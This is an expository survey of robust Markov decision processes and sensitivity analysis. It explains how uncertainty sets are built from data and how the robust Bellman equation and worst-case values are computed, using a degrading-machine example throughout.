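# Markov decision processes with uncertain transition probabilities: worst-case guarantees and sensitivity analysis

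## Markov decision processes and two questions about uncertain probabilities

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of a system that moves at random between states while someone chooses actions that influence its next state. In the late 1940s and the 1950s, operations researchers used MDPs mostly to decide how much stock to hold over time, according to Grand-Clément's (2026) lecture notes, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. MDPs are now also used in medicine, engineering, ecology and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. Using an MDP requires a probability for every possible move, and most of these probabilities are estimates. Researchers have dealt with errors in the estimates in two ways. Some replace each estimate with a set of plausible values and compute the worst result over that set. Others keep the estimate and compute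 how fast the result changes as the probability changes.

### The ordinary model

An MDP has finite sets of states and actions. For each state s and action u, it has a probability P(s′ | s, u) of moving to each next state s′ and a reward R(s, u, s′) for that move. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. If a patient's risk depends on the number of past relapses, the assumption holds only if the state includes that number.

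A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In general, it may depend on everything that has happened so far, and it may choose actions at random. Both features are awkward in practice. Grand-Clément gives the example of healthcare, where a doctor would have to explain why a random number generator chose the treatment. The simplest policies always take the same action in a given state. Fixing such a policy turns the decision process into a Markov chain, which consists only of states and the probabilities of moving between them.

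The value of a policy is the number the analyst cares about, often the expected discounted reward. This is the expected sum of all future rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. Discounting makes distant rewards count for less. In the original interpretation from the 1950s, 1 − γ is the probability that the process stops at any given step and yields no further rewards. With γ = 0.99, the process would last 100 steps on average.

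The best achievable value from each state satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over u of Σ P(s′ | s, u) · [R(s, u, s′) + γ V(s′)], where the sum is over all next states s′.

A state's value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible next states and maximised over the available actions. V appears on both sides of the equation, which has exactly one solution. Value iteration approaches that solution by starting from any guess for V, putting it into the right-hand side, and repeating with the result as the new guess. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Once V is known, choosing a maximising action in every state gives a policy that is optimal from every starting state, and no policy with memory or randomisation does better.

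In safety work, the value is usually the probability of ever reaching a failure state. Rewards and discounting are then unnecessary, as Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) explain in their survey, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. For a fixed policy, the failure state has value 1, any state from which failure is impossible has value 0, and every other state has the probability-weighted average of the values of its possible next states. A decision maker who wants to avoid failure replaces the maximum over actions in the Bellman equation with a minimum.

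For a fixed policy, the value also has a closed formula, V = (I − γL)⁻¹ρ, where L is the matrix of the Markov chain's transition probabilities, ρ is the list of expected one-step rewards and I is the identity matrix. The inverse adds up all the paths through the chain, and a path can use the same transition many times, so V contains products and powers of the probabilities. If an estimated entry of L is off by 0.02, finding the size of the resulting error in V therefore requires a calculation.

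### Why the probabilities are uncertain

Everything above takes P as given. In *Robust dynamic programming*, Iyengar (2002) wrote that in practice analysts estimated P from historical data and then computed the optimal policy as if the estimate were correct. Iyengar also warned that the optimal policy is quite sensitive to errors in P, and that ignoring these errors can seriously degrade performance.

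The most obvious source of error is a shortage of data. A model with 100 states and 5 actions needs 500 separate probability distributions, and even a large data set may contain only a handful of observations for some of them. In software verification, the analyst can in principle read the model off the program, but Suilen and colleagues note that the full model often has too many states for anyone to build. Verifiers then estimate the probabilities from sampled runs, which introduces statistical error.

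Models are also simpler than the systems they represent, sometimes on purpose. Kern, Simroth and Zähle (2019), in *First-order sensitivity of the optimal value in a Markov decision model*, came to the subject from transport planning, where modellers often leave out unlikely events because there are no records to estimate them from. Such an event may still have a large effect on expected cost. Conditions also change, as when a machine wears out or a hospital starts to admit sicker patients. The old records then no longer describe the system, and collecting more from the same period doesn't help.

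Uncertainty about the transition probabilities differs from the randomness that an MDP already contains. Chance inside the model is usually called aleatoric uncertainty, and ignorance about the model is called epistemic uncertainty. For example, more data reduces ignorance about a coin's bias, but the next toss is still random. Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, argue that ordinary MDPs capture aleatoric uncertainty well enough but do not account robustly for epistemic uncertainty.

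Mannor et al. (2007), in *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*, describe how to separate chance within the model from ignorance about its parameters. With the parameters and policy fixed, the total reward still varies across many simulated runs of equal length from the same starting state, and this variation comes from chance within the model. Repeating the simulation with another plausible estimate of the parameters gives a second average reward. The difference between the two averages reflects ignorance about the model, and simulating more runs under either estimate will not remove this difference.

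The distinction affects what a worst-case analysis protects against. The analysis normally takes the worst *expected* value over the plausible models. The thesis *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) notes that using the expected value within each model ignores how much outcomes vary by chance under that model. This is reasonable for a policy that will run thousands of times, because good and bad luck average out, but less reassuring for a decision made only once.

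Terminology varies. Iyengar followed a convention from decision analysis in which "uncertainty" means randomness with known probabilities and "ambiguity" means unknown probabilities. Most later authors use "uncertainty set" for the set of transition probabilities that the analyst considers possible.

### Two questions

A robust MDP is an MDP whose transition probabilities are known only to lie in an uncertainty set, which analysts typically build from confidence intervals around the estimates. Its robust value is the worst value that any model in the set produces. This is the lowest expected reward or, when the value is a probability of failure, the highest such probability.

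Authors commonly describe this as a game in which the decision maker picks a policy, and an adversary, also called nature, then picks the probabilities in the set that hurt that policy most. The adversary is only a way to describe taking a minimum, and does not imply that the machine or the patient is hostile. If the true probabilities lie in the set, the policy's true value is guaranteed to be no worse than its robust value. The analyst does not have to say which models in the set are more likely than others. But the guarantee depends entirely on the set containing the true probabilities, so an analyst who chooses too small a set may rely on a guarantee that does not hold.

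The other question is which uncertain parameter affects the value most. The analyst starts from the nominal model, which uses the single best estimate of each probability, and computes the sensitivity to each parameter, meaning the partial derivative of the value with respect to it. A sensitivity is a rate of change at one point, so it guarantees nothing about models further away, but it helps the analyst decide where to spend effort. In the reliability slides *Component Importance*, Rausand recommends starting with rough estimates, computing the sensitivities, and then spending most of the time on good data for the parameters that matter most, since looking for better data on a component with almost no influence may be wasted effort.

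The first question matters more to a regulator who must approve or reject a design, and the second to an engineer with a month of testing to allocate. A worst-case analysis requires the width of each probability's range, but a derivative is calculated without it. The derivative can therefore be large for a probability already known to three decimal places and small for one that has never been measured.

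### A machine that degrades

A small model with two uncertain parameters illustrates both questions. A machine in normal operation either degrades, with probability a, or finishes its task. A degraded machine either returns to normal operation, with probability r, or fails. Finishing and failing are final. The operator's maintenance rule is fixed, so the model is a Markov chain with four states. The value of interest is the probability of failure.

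Write f for the probability that a machine now in normal operation eventually fails, and g for the same probability when the machine is degraded. Averaging over the next state gives two equations:

f = a·g + (1 − a)·0

g = r·f + (1 − r)·1

Putting the second into the first gives f = a·r·f + a(1 − r). Collecting the terms in f gives

f = a(1 − r) / (1 − ar).

The numerator is the chance of degrading and then failing straight away. The denominator accounts for the loop in which the machine degrades, recovers, and faces the same risks again, which has probability ar. With the nominal values a = 0.10 and r = 0.80, the numerator is 0.02 and the denominator is 0.92, so f = 2.17%, compared with 2.00% if the loop is ignored.

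The two kinds of uncertainty are easy to tell apart here. Over 10,000 tasks, the nominal model predicts about 217 failures, give or take about 15 from chance alone. But the accuracy of that prediction depends on the estimates of a and r, and simulating another million tasks with a = 0.10 and r = 0.80 will not reveal an error in the estimate of a.

Now suppose the maintenance records are sparse, and the engineer considers any a in [0.05, 0.15] and any r in [0.65, 0.95] plausible. The nominal values are the midpoints of these ranges, and the range for r is three times as wide as the range for a.

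### How the two lines of work developed

An early report on uncertain probabilities was Silver's (1963) *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards*, written at MIT for the Office of Naval Research. Satia and Lave (1973), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*, set out two approaches that have both lasted. The game-theoretic approach looks for the best policy under either the worst or the most favourable probabilities. In the Bayesian approach, the analyst assigns probabilities to the possible models and averages over them. White and Eldeib (1994), in *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities*, let the analyst describe each distribution by a finite number of linear inequalities, which suit both statistical confidence limits and verbal statements about what is likely.

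Intervals are a simpler special case. In *Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, Givan, Leach and Dean (1997) gave each transition probability and reward a lower and an upper bound, and computed an interval of values for each state instead of a single number. The 2000 journal version shows that their algorithms converge in a polynomial number of iterations for a fixed discount factor. Such intervals can arise without statistical estimation. When a modeller merges several states into one to save computation, the merged state has a range of transition probabilities even if the original probabilities were exact. Researchers in formal methods, the field that verifies hardware and software mathematically, used a similar model called interval Markov chains, and Suilen and colleagues trace robust MDPs back to both models.

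Iyengar criticized earlier work on general sets for not explaining how to construct the set and for needing at least ten times as much computation as an ordinary MDP. Two 2005 papers, Iyengar's (the published form of the 2002 report) and Nilim and El Ghaoui's, addressed both problems. They included the adversary's choice of probabilities in the Bellman equation and used sets that come from statistical estimation and add little computation. In a path-planning example, Nilim and El Ghaoui found that the robust policy had a much better worst-case expected travel time than the ordinary optimal policy, even when the level of uncertainty was only a crude guess.

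Iyengar objected that an earlier report by Nilim and El Ghaoui wrote down a robust Bellman equation without proving that its solution is the robust value. The proof requires the set of possible transition probabilities to be rectangular, meaning that the adversary can choose the probabilities for each state and action separately. Iyengar also acknowledged that Nilim and El Ghaoui were the first to use sets built from confidence regions.

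The worst case and the Bayesian average can now be seen as two cases of one framework. In *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) treat the unknown transition probabilities as random variables and score each policy by a risk measure, a rule that turns the resulting distribution of returns into one number. Different risk measures give different earlier models. For the large class of risk measures that depend only on the distribution of returns, they determine exactly which ones work with dynamic programming, the step-by-step method behind the Bellman equation.

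Sensitivity analysis developed separately, in more than one field. In reliability engineering, Z. W. Birnbaum proposed in 1969 measuring a component's importance by the partial derivative of the system's reliability with respect to the component's reliability, and Rausand's slides still begin with that measure. For Markov chains, *Perturbations of a Finite Markov Chain* (1973) noted that a transition matrix inferred from data is only approximate, and sought bounds on the chain's long-run behaviour. It credits P. J. Schweitzer with an earlier answer, a series expansion in the difference between the true and approximate matrices.

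The first results in dynamic programming were about continuity and error bounds. Müller (1997), in *How Does the Value Function of a Markov Decision Process Depend...*, found conditions under which small changes in the probabilities cause only small changes in the optimal value. Kern and colleagues later defined a derivative of the optimal value so that planners could check whether an unlikely event is safe to leave out of a model before paying to collect data on it.

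## Building uncertainty sets from data

Most uncertainty sets start from counts of how often the operator took each action in each state (N) and how often the system then moved to a given next state (k). The empirical frequency k/N estimates the transition probability. Suppose the maintenance log for the machine in the previous section covers 670 steps in normal operation, 67 of which ended in degradation, and 67 steps in the degraded state, 54 of which ended in recovery. Then the estimated probability of degrading, a, is 0.10, and the estimated probability of recovering, r, is 0.81.

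### Intervals for single probabilities

A confidence interval puts a margin around k/N so that, with a chosen confidence, the interval contains the true probability. The simplest margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent observations between 0 and 1 is likely to stray from its mean. If the analyst accepts a chance α of missing the true probability, the interval is k/N ± ε, where

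ε = √(ln(2/α) / (2N)).

At 90% confidence, α is 0.1. With 100 samples, ε = √(ln 20 / 200), or about 0.122, and with 1,000 samples it is about 0.039. Halving the margin takes four times as much data. For the machine, the margins are 0.047 for a and 0.150 for r. These give nearly the ranges the engineer considered plausible, [0.05, 0.15] and [0.65, 0.95]. The range for r is wider because the log has only a tenth as many steps from the degraded state.

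Hoeffding's margin depends on N but not on k, so a transition that never occurred gets the same margin as one that occurred half the time. The Clopper–Pearson interval instead uses the exact binomial distribution of k. Its upper end is the transition probability at which a count of k or fewer has a chance of α/2, and its lower end is the one at which a count of k or more has that chance. For 10 occurrences in 100 samples, Hoeffding's interval is 0 to 0.222 once the negative part is cut off, while Clopper–Pearson gives about 0.055 to 0.164.

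The difference matters in safety work, where the important transitions are often rare. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) gives the example of a die thrown five times. If one face never comes up, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 90% confidence interval of 0 to 0.55 for its probability, while Clopper–Pearson gives 0 to 0.45. The paper found that programs for verifying unknown MDPs relied mostly on Hoeffding's inequality. Using better intervals together with knowledge of the model's structure reduced the number of samples needed by up to two orders of magnitude.

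### One error budget for the whole model

If each of two intervals has a 10% chance of missing its target, the chance that at least one misses may be as high as 20%. The union bound is the general rule that the chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate chances. An analyst who wants an overall error rate of at most δ therefore divides δ by the number of unknown probabilities to get α for each interval. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, by Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, divides δ equally among all combinations of state, action and next state.

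In the machine, an interval for a also fixes the interval for 1 − a, so two intervals cover the whole model. With α = 0.05 for each, the margins grow from 0.047 to 0.052 for a and from 0.150 to 0.166 for r. Margins also grow slowly in larger models, because they depend on the number of intervals only through a logarithm. With 5,000 unknown probabilities and 1,000 samples for each state and action, the margin is 0.076, about twice the margin for a single probability. An action with only one known next state needs no interval, so it uses none of the error budget.

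Pooling counts can help far more if the analyst knows that several transitions have the same probability. *Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains* (Badings, Junges and colleagues, 2023) describes a vehicle crossing a grid with several types of terrain, where the probability of slipping depends only on the terrain. A slip on sand in any cell is therefore evidence about the same probability. Schnitzer and colleagues add up the trials and slips over all transitions that share a probability and compute one interval from the totals.

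Suppose 50 sandy cells share the same transition probability and have 20 samples each. Fifty separate Hoeffding intervals, at 90% confidence overall, have margins of 0.42. One pooled interval has a margin of 0.039, because it uses all 1,000 samples and the 10% error probability is no longer split among 50 intervals. Real models can contain a lot of such repetition. In one of Schnitzer and colleagues' test models, a Mars rover on a 50-by-50 grid, about a million transitions use only 643 distinct formulas for their probabilities.

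However, pooling transitions with different probabilities can produce an interval that contains none of them. If the slip probability is 0.10 in half of the cells and 0.30 in the other half, the pooled interval runs from about 0.16 to 0.24. If separate intervals for two supposedly equal probabilities don't overlap, the data contradict the assumption that they are equal. Schnitzer and colleagues prove that such contradictions arise with probability at most δ when the assumed structure is correct. When probabilities depend on the same parameter through different formulas, pooling doesn't apply, and the intervals should be projected onto the shared parameter instead.

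### What the guarantee means

A policy's worst value over the set bounds its true value whenever the set contains the true model. Since all the intervals are correct with probability at least 1 − δ, it follows that

Pr[worst value of π over the set ≤ true value of π, for every policy π] ≥ 1 − δ.

The inequality reverses for a probability of failure. Computer scientists call such guarantees "probably approximately correct" (PAC). The guarantee holds for all policies at once, so the analyst can choose a policy after looking at the data.

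The confidence level 1 − δ describes the procedure for collecting data and building the set. The machine has one fixed value of r, and a particular interval either contains it or doesn't. If engineers repeated the procedure many times with δ = 0.1, at least 90% of the resulting sets would contain the true model. They could not tell which ones, and the guarantee does not limit how bad the true value may be when the set does not contain the true model.

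### Shapes of uncertainty sets

Let p denote a possible distribution over the next states after a given state and action, and let p̂ denote the empirical frequencies. Each shape below constrains p for one state-action pair, and the uncertainty set for the whole model combines the constraints for all such pairs.

An interval set has a lower bound l and an upper bound h for each next state:

{p : l(s′) ≤ p(s′) ≤ h(s′) for every s′, and Σ p(s′) = 1}.

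An interval set suits cases where the bounds come from different sources, such as a log for one transition and a manufacturer's tolerance for another. It ignores any relation between the probabilities except that they must sum to 1.

An L1 ball limits the total deviation from the estimate:

{p : Σ |p(s′) − p̂(s′)| ≤ ψ}.

By the Weissman inequality, a radius of ψ = √((2/N) ln(2ᴷ/α)) is sufficient for K possible next states, N independent samples and an error rate of α. In *Beyond Confidence Regions*, Petrik and Russell (2019) cover a whole model by dividing the total error rate equally among all state-action pairs.

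L1 balls suit problems in which many outcomes are somewhat bad, and intervals suit problems with one disastrous outcome. For an action with ten next states, each observed 100 times in 1,000 samples, and 90% confidence for the whole distribution, the Hoeffding intervals have margins of 0.051. The adversary can raise five probabilities and lower the other five by that much, which moves 0.26 of the probability in total. The L1 ball has a radius of 0.136, but L1 distance counts moved probability twice, once where it leaves and once where it arrives, so the adversary can move only 0.068. It can move all of that to the single worst state, whereas the intervals allow it to add only 0.051 there. The radius of an L1 ball also grows roughly with the square root of the number of next states. Meggendorfer and colleagues recommend first rewriting an action with many next states as several steps with few.

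A Kullback–Leibler ball measures the deviation by likelihood:

{p : Σ p̂(s′) ln(p̂(s′)/p(s′)) ≤ β}.

Multiplied by N, the sum is the drop in the log-likelihood of the data when p replaces p̂. The set therefore contains every distribution whose log-likelihood is at most a chosen amount below that of p̂, the best fit. Like Clopper–Pearson, it allows little absolute error for rare transitions. It never lets an observed transition have probability zero, since the sum would be infinite, but it allows unobserved transitions some probability. Some papers swap p and p̂ in the formula. The swapped version rules out every transition missing from the data, so it is safe only if every possible transition has been observed.

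Petrik and Russell objected that likelihood-based sets lacked guarantees for finite samples. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) has since proved such a guarantee for a set that amounts to a Kullback–Leibler ball around the empirical frequencies.

The chi-squared divergence, Σ (p(s′) − p̂(s′))²/p̂(s′), gives an ellipsoidal uncertainty set that approximates the Kullback–Leibler ball well when the counts are large but poorly when they are small.

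All the shapes so far treat the next states as mere labels. A Wasserstein ball uses the distance d(i, j) between states:

{p : W(p, p̂) ≤ β}, where W(p, p̂) = min Σ κ(i, j) · d(i, j).

Here κ(i, j) is the amount of probability moved from state i to state j, and the minimum is over all ways of turning p̂ into p. If the states are stock levels and β is 0.5, the adversary can shift half of the probability by one unit, or just over 1% of it by 43 units. This set suits states that are measured quantities, where an estimate is more likely to be slightly off than far off. It requires a meaningful distance between states, and states such as "degraded" and "failed" have no obvious distance between them.

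A general polytope, {p : Ap ≤ b}, is the set of distributions that satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities. Interval sets and L1 balls are special cases. Polytopes can also express judgements such as "recovery is at least twice as likely as failure", which White and Eldeib had in mind in 1994. The uncertainty set may also be a short list of complete models. Suilen, Badings and colleagues mention robotics, where each model describes one world the robot might be in.

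### When the guarantee fails

The formulas assume independent samples from one fixed distribution. Successive states of a Markov chain depend on each other, but the Markov property makes the outcomes of taking the same action in the same state independent. Analysts can therefore split a long log into separate data sets, one for each state-action pair.

This fails if the state leaves out something relevant. Suppose the machine recovers less often in the weeks after a poor repair, but the model has no state for "recently repaired". Recoveries and failures then come in runs, so 67 observations contain less information than the formula assumes. More data narrows the interval, but around an average over good and bad weeks.

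Omitting a possible outcome from the model is just as serious. If no fires occurred in 670 steps, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the probability of fire is still 0.45% per step. A model without a fire state sets that probability to zero, and it stays at zero however much the other intervals are widened.

More generally, finite data can never show that a transition is impossible. Kueffner and colleagues give the example of tossing a coin until it lands heads. If heads has any positive probability, the chance of eventually seeing heads is 1; otherwise it is 0. No finite run of tails can settle which is true. A guarantee about what eventually happens therefore requires the analyst to know which transitions exist, or to assume a minimum probability for those that do. When the analyst knows that a transition exists but its interval includes zero, the lower bound is usually replaced with a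 small positive number, because a bound of zero complicates the verification of some properties. It is riskier to treat every transition missing from the data as impossible, as Petrik and Russell did in their experiments to narrow the Hoeffding sets. After five throws of the die, this rule would exclude at least one face.

Continuous state spaces add another approximation, because the analyst has to divide them into cells. Zhang and Soudjani (2025), in *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems*, build interval MDPs this way from sampled data, without assuming a particular form for the noise. Their guarantee holds only in the limit of infinite data. The error shrinks at the rate n^(−1/(3+d)) for n samples and d dimensions, so halving the error when d = 2 takes about 32 times as much data.

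#### Looking at the data repeatedly

Many verification programs collect samples, build intervals, compute bounds on the value, and collect more samples if the bounds are too wide. Each interval is valid for a sample size fixed in advance, but in these programs the data determine when sampling stops. Kueffner and colleagues compare this to repeating an experiment until the result looks right, and they found the mistake in most of the published methods they examined. The usual intervals shrink in proportion to 1/√N, but the occasional large errors in the empirical frequency shrink slightly more slowly. If sampling continues indefinitely, an analyst who recomputes the interval after every sample is therefore certain to get one that excludes the true probability.

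The remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true value with probability at least 1 − δ, however long sampling continues. One construction keeps a score, starting at 1, for each possible value q of a transition probability. Before each sample, the analyst uses the frequencies so far to assign a probability to each outcome. After the sample, the analyst multiplies the score by the probability assigned to the actual outcome, divided by that outcome's probability under q. If q is the true value, the expected score is always 1, and the chance that the score ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The analyst discards q when its score reaches 1/δ, and the remaining values form the interval.

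Confidence sequences also work for logs like the machine's, in which the number of degraded steps is random. Their intervals are slightly wider than an interval for one fixed sample size, but they let a program use each new sample immediately. One such program, by Kueffner and colleagues, needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best method.

#### Changing conditions

None of these intervals is reliable if the transition probabilities drift, and a large body of old data makes the problem worse by producing a narrow interval around an outdated value. In *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022) propose intervals that can move as new data arrive. Each updated bound is a weighted average of the old bound and the newly observed frequency, with the old bound weighted as if it represented a certain number of past samples. When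 the new frequency falls outside the interval, the method gives the old bound less weight.

For example, suppose the interval for r is [0.75, 0.85] and carries the weight of 100 samples, or 50 if new data conflict with it. If 80 of the next 100 degraded steps end in recovery, the interval shrinks to [0.775, 0.825]. If only 50 do, the lower bound drops to 0.58, whereas the full weight would give 0.63. In a changing environment, the weights are also capped so that new data can still shift the interval.

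Suilen and colleagues tested this on a chain of 30 states in which the best action moves forward with probability 0.95. After 100 to 100,000 runs, they swapped the probabilities, which made the best action the worst. Only the moving intervals led to the optimal policy both before and after the change, and a lower ceiling made them adapt faster. But the intervals have no stated confidence, and Meggendorfer and colleagues point out that this method cannot give a PAC guarantee.

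### Bayesian sets, and sets that leave out the true model

A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior distribution over the possible transition probabilities and updates it with the counts. The standard choice is a Dirichlet prior, which is updated by adding each count to the corresponding parameter. Petrik and Russell give an example with three next states, a uniform prior equivalent to one observation of each, and observed counts of 3, 2 and 5. The updated distribution has parameters 4, 3 and 6, and its mean is about (0.31, 0.23, 0.46). They then draw many samples from this distribution and choose the smallest L1 ball around the mean that leaves out no more than the permitted share of them.

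Unlike a Hoeffding guarantee, a Bayesian guarantee treats the data as fixed and the true model as random, so the set contains the true model with probability 1 − δ given these data and this prior. Real prior knowledge, such as knowing that demand follows a normal distribution with a known spread, can make the set much smaller than a Hoeffding set, but the probability is only as trustworthy as the prior.

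Petrik and Russell also argue that a set can give a valid bound without containing the true model. In the machine example, a higher r always lowers the probability of failure. If the true r is 0.80, an engineer's set that contains only 0.70 still gives a valid upper bound on that probability.

In general, the robust calculation uses the set only to find the lowest average Σ p(s′)·v(s′), where v(s′) is the robust value of each next state. The bound holds if this lowest average is no higher than the average under the true probabilities for every state and action the policy uses. A confidence region meets this condition for every possible v at once. This is more than the analyst needs, and it makes the set larger.

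The difficulty is that the set now depends on v, which in turn depends on the set. Petrik and Russell's algorithm starts with a list containing one guess for v, builds a small set that is safe for that guess, and solves the robust MDP. If the resulting v fails the safety check, the algorithm adds that v to the list and builds a set that is safe for the whole list. This may never finish, in which case the algorithm falls back on the ordinary Bayesian sets wherever the check still fails.

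One test used a single action with five next states worth 1 to 5, and simulated 200 data sets for each sample size. At 95% confidence, the guarantee allows 5% of the lower bounds to exceed the true value. About 5% did with the new sets, and none did with Hoeffding sets or ordinary Bayesian sets. On two complete MDPs, even the new sets produced no violations, so they were still larger than necessary. A confidence region remains valid for any policy and any reward, but the new, smaller sets are each fitted to one value function and have to be rebuilt when the objective changes.

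## The worst-case value and the policy that achieves it

The robust approach looks for the policy whose worst value over the uncertainty set is best. Let Ω be the uncertainty set and V(π, P) the value of policy π when the transition probabilities are P. The best robust value that any policy can reach is

max over π of min over P in Ω of V(π, P).

The decision maker moves first, and the adversary responds. For a probability of failure, the decision maker minimises a maximum instead.

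The problem is hard in this form. With 100 states and 5 actions, the adversary has to choose 500 distributions together, and the value depends on products of their entries. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) notes that for general sets even evaluating one fixed policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. Researchers usually avoid this difficulty by requiring the set to be rectangular.

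### Rectangular sets

A set Ω of possible transition probabilities is (s,a)-rectangular if the adversary can choose the distribution for each state-action pair independently of its choices for other pairs. Formally, Ω is the Cartesian product of sets Ω(s, u), one for each state s and action u. A set is s-rectangular if the adversary's choices are independent between states but may be linked between actions in the same state. Every (s,a)-rectangular set is also s-rectangular.

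Suilen and colleagues illustrate the definitions with three unknown probabilities. Two of them, x and y, belong to different actions in the same state, and z belongs to another state. If each can lie anywhere in [0.1, 0.9], the uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular. If y must always be twice x, the set is only s-rectangular. If z must also equal x, the set is neither.

A set of models is s-rectangular if, for any two models in it, the set also contains every model that uses the first one's probabilities in some states and the second one's in the rest. The machine's set is s-rectangular. For example, the engineer accepts (a = 0.05, r = 0.65) and (a = 0.15, r = 0.95), and also accepts the mixture (a = 0.15, r = 0.65). The set for the vehicle on sandy terrain is not s-rectangular, because all the sandy cells share one slip probability. Sets built from a separate confidence region for each state-action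 pair, as in the previous section, are always (s,a)-rectangular.

### The robust Bellman equation

For an (s,a)-rectangular set, the best robust value from each state satisfies

V(s) = max over u of min over p in Ω(s, u) of Σ p(s′) · [R(s, u, s′) + γ V(s′)].

The only change from the ordinary Bellman equation is the minimum over p. Each minimum involves one distribution, so the adversary's choice of a whole model splits into a small problem for each state and action. Iyengar proved this first for a process with a fixed number of steps. The reward for the current step depends only on the current distribution, and under rectangularity, choosing that distribution does not restrict later choices. The adversary can therefore minimise the later rewards first and put the result into the current step, working backwards from the end.

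A process without a last step needs a different argument. Take two guesses, V and W, that differ by at most d in any state, and put both into the right-hand side. For a given action and distribution, the two results differ by at most γd, because the next state's value enters as an average multiplied by γ. Neither taking the minimum over distributions nor taking the maximum over actions can widen this gap. The right-hand side is therefore a contraction, meaning that applying it to any two guesses shrinks the largest difference between them to at most γ times its original size.

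The equation therefore has only one solution. If V and W both solve it, the right-hand side leaves each of them unchanged, so their distance d satisfies d ≤ γd, which forces d = 0. A solution exists because each update changes the values by at most γ times as much as the one before, so repeated updates converge from any starting guess. The size of the last update limits the remaining error. With γ = 0.9, if an update changes no state's value by more than 0.01, the guess it started from was within 0.1 of the solution.

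We still need to check that the solution, V\*, is the best robust value. Suppose the decision maker takes a maximising action in every state. Then the expected reward for one step plus γ times the expected V\* of the next state is at least V\* of the current state, whichever allowed distribution the adversary uses. Applying this inequality at every step shows that the policy earns at least V\* in every model in the set.

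To show that no policy has a robust value above V\*, let the adversary pick a minimising distribution for every state and action. Because the set is rectangular, these picks form a single model in Ω. V\* solves the ordinary Bellman equation in that model, so no policy has a value above V\* there, even with memory or randomisation. A policy's robust value is at most its value in that model, so it can't exceed V\* either.

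The argument also proves that some deterministic, memoryless policy is optimal and that the value does not depend on who moves first. If the adversary announced its worst model in advance, the decision maker would still get V\*. Nilim and El Ghaoui call this property perfect duality, and their result also covers nonconvex sets, such as a short list of candidate distributions for each state and action.

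Only the last part of the proof used rectangularity. As Grand-Clément points out, the equation has exactly one solution for any compact (closed and bounded) set, rectangular or not. Without rectangularity, the worst distributions for different states may not all belong to the same model, in which case the solution may be lower than the true robust value. Iyengar described rectangularity as a minimal requirement. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) later showed that the Bellman equation for a fixed policy also holds for some sets that are not (s,a)-rectangular.

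Failure probabilities need extra care because they are not discounted. Suppose a machine had a = 1 and r = 1, and so degraded and recovered forever. Its equations would reduce to f = g and g = f, which hold whenever f and g are equal, although the true probability of failure is 0. To avoid such cases, analysts often require every model in the set to agree on which transitions are possible, a condition that Suilen and colleagues call graph preservation. An interval from 0 to 0.1 violates this condition, but one from 0.001 to 0.1 does not.

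### The adversary's problem in one state

For intervals, the adversary's problem is easy to solve by hand. Suppose an action leads to three next states worth 10, 4 and 0, with the reward and discount already included, and that their probabilities lie in [0.2, 0.5], [0.3, 0.6] and [0.1, 0.4]. The adversary first gives every state its lower bound, which uses 0.6 of the probability and leaves 0.4 to hand out. The state worth 0 does the most damage but has room for only 0.3 more. The remaining 0.1 goes to the state worth 4. The result is (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), with a value of

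0.2 · 10 + 0.4 · 4 + 0.4 · 0 = 3.6.

The adversary cannot lower the value further. Doing so would require moving probability from a better state to a worse one, but the state worth 10 is already at its lower bound and the state worth 0 is at its upper bound. Allocating probability to the best states first instead gives (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and the most favourable value, 6.6.

The adversary's choice depends only on how the next states rank by value. If the middle state were worth 9 instead of 4, the worst distribution would be the same. During value iteration, the worst distribution for an action therefore changes only when two of its next states swap ranks.

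Similarly, for an L1 ball, the adversary adds half of the radius to the probability of the worst state and takes the same amount from the best states. With the estimate (0.35, 0.40, 0.25) and a radius of 0.3, it moves 0.15 from the state worth 10 to the state worth 0. The result happens to be (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) again, with the same value of 3.6.

#### Linear programs for polytopes

For a general polytope, sorting the states is not enough, and the adversary has to solve a linear program. Write c(s′) for R(s, u, s′) + γV(s′), the worth of each next state. The problem is to

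minimise Σ c(s′)p(s′) subject to Ap ≤ b, Σ p(s′) = 1 and p ≥ 0.

This program has a dual, a maximisation problem with the same optimal value:

maximise λ − b·y subject to λ − (Aᵀy)(s′) ≤ c(s′) for every s′, and y ≥ 0.

The number λ corresponds to the condition that the probabilities sum to 1, and y has one entry for each inequality in Ap ≤ b. In the interval example, the solution has λ = 4 and entries of 4 for the upper bound on the worst state and 6 for the lower bound on the best state, which gives a value of 4 − 0.4 · 4 + 0.2 · 6 = 3.6. Any y and λ that satisfy the constraints give a lower bound on the value the adversary can achieve, so these three numbers prove that 3.6 is the minimum.

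The dual is useful because it turns the minimum inside the Bellman equation into a maximum, which fits into a larger maximisation. For a fixed deterministic policy π, a single linear program gives the robust value in every state:

maximise Σ V(s) subject to, for every state s,

V(s) ≤ λₛ − bₛ·yₛ,

λₛ − (Aₛᵀyₛ)(s′) ≤ R(s, π(s), s′) + γV(s′) for every s′, and yₛ ≥ 0.

*On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Suilen and Pérez, 2026) uses robust linear programming to prove that this evaluation takes polynomial time.

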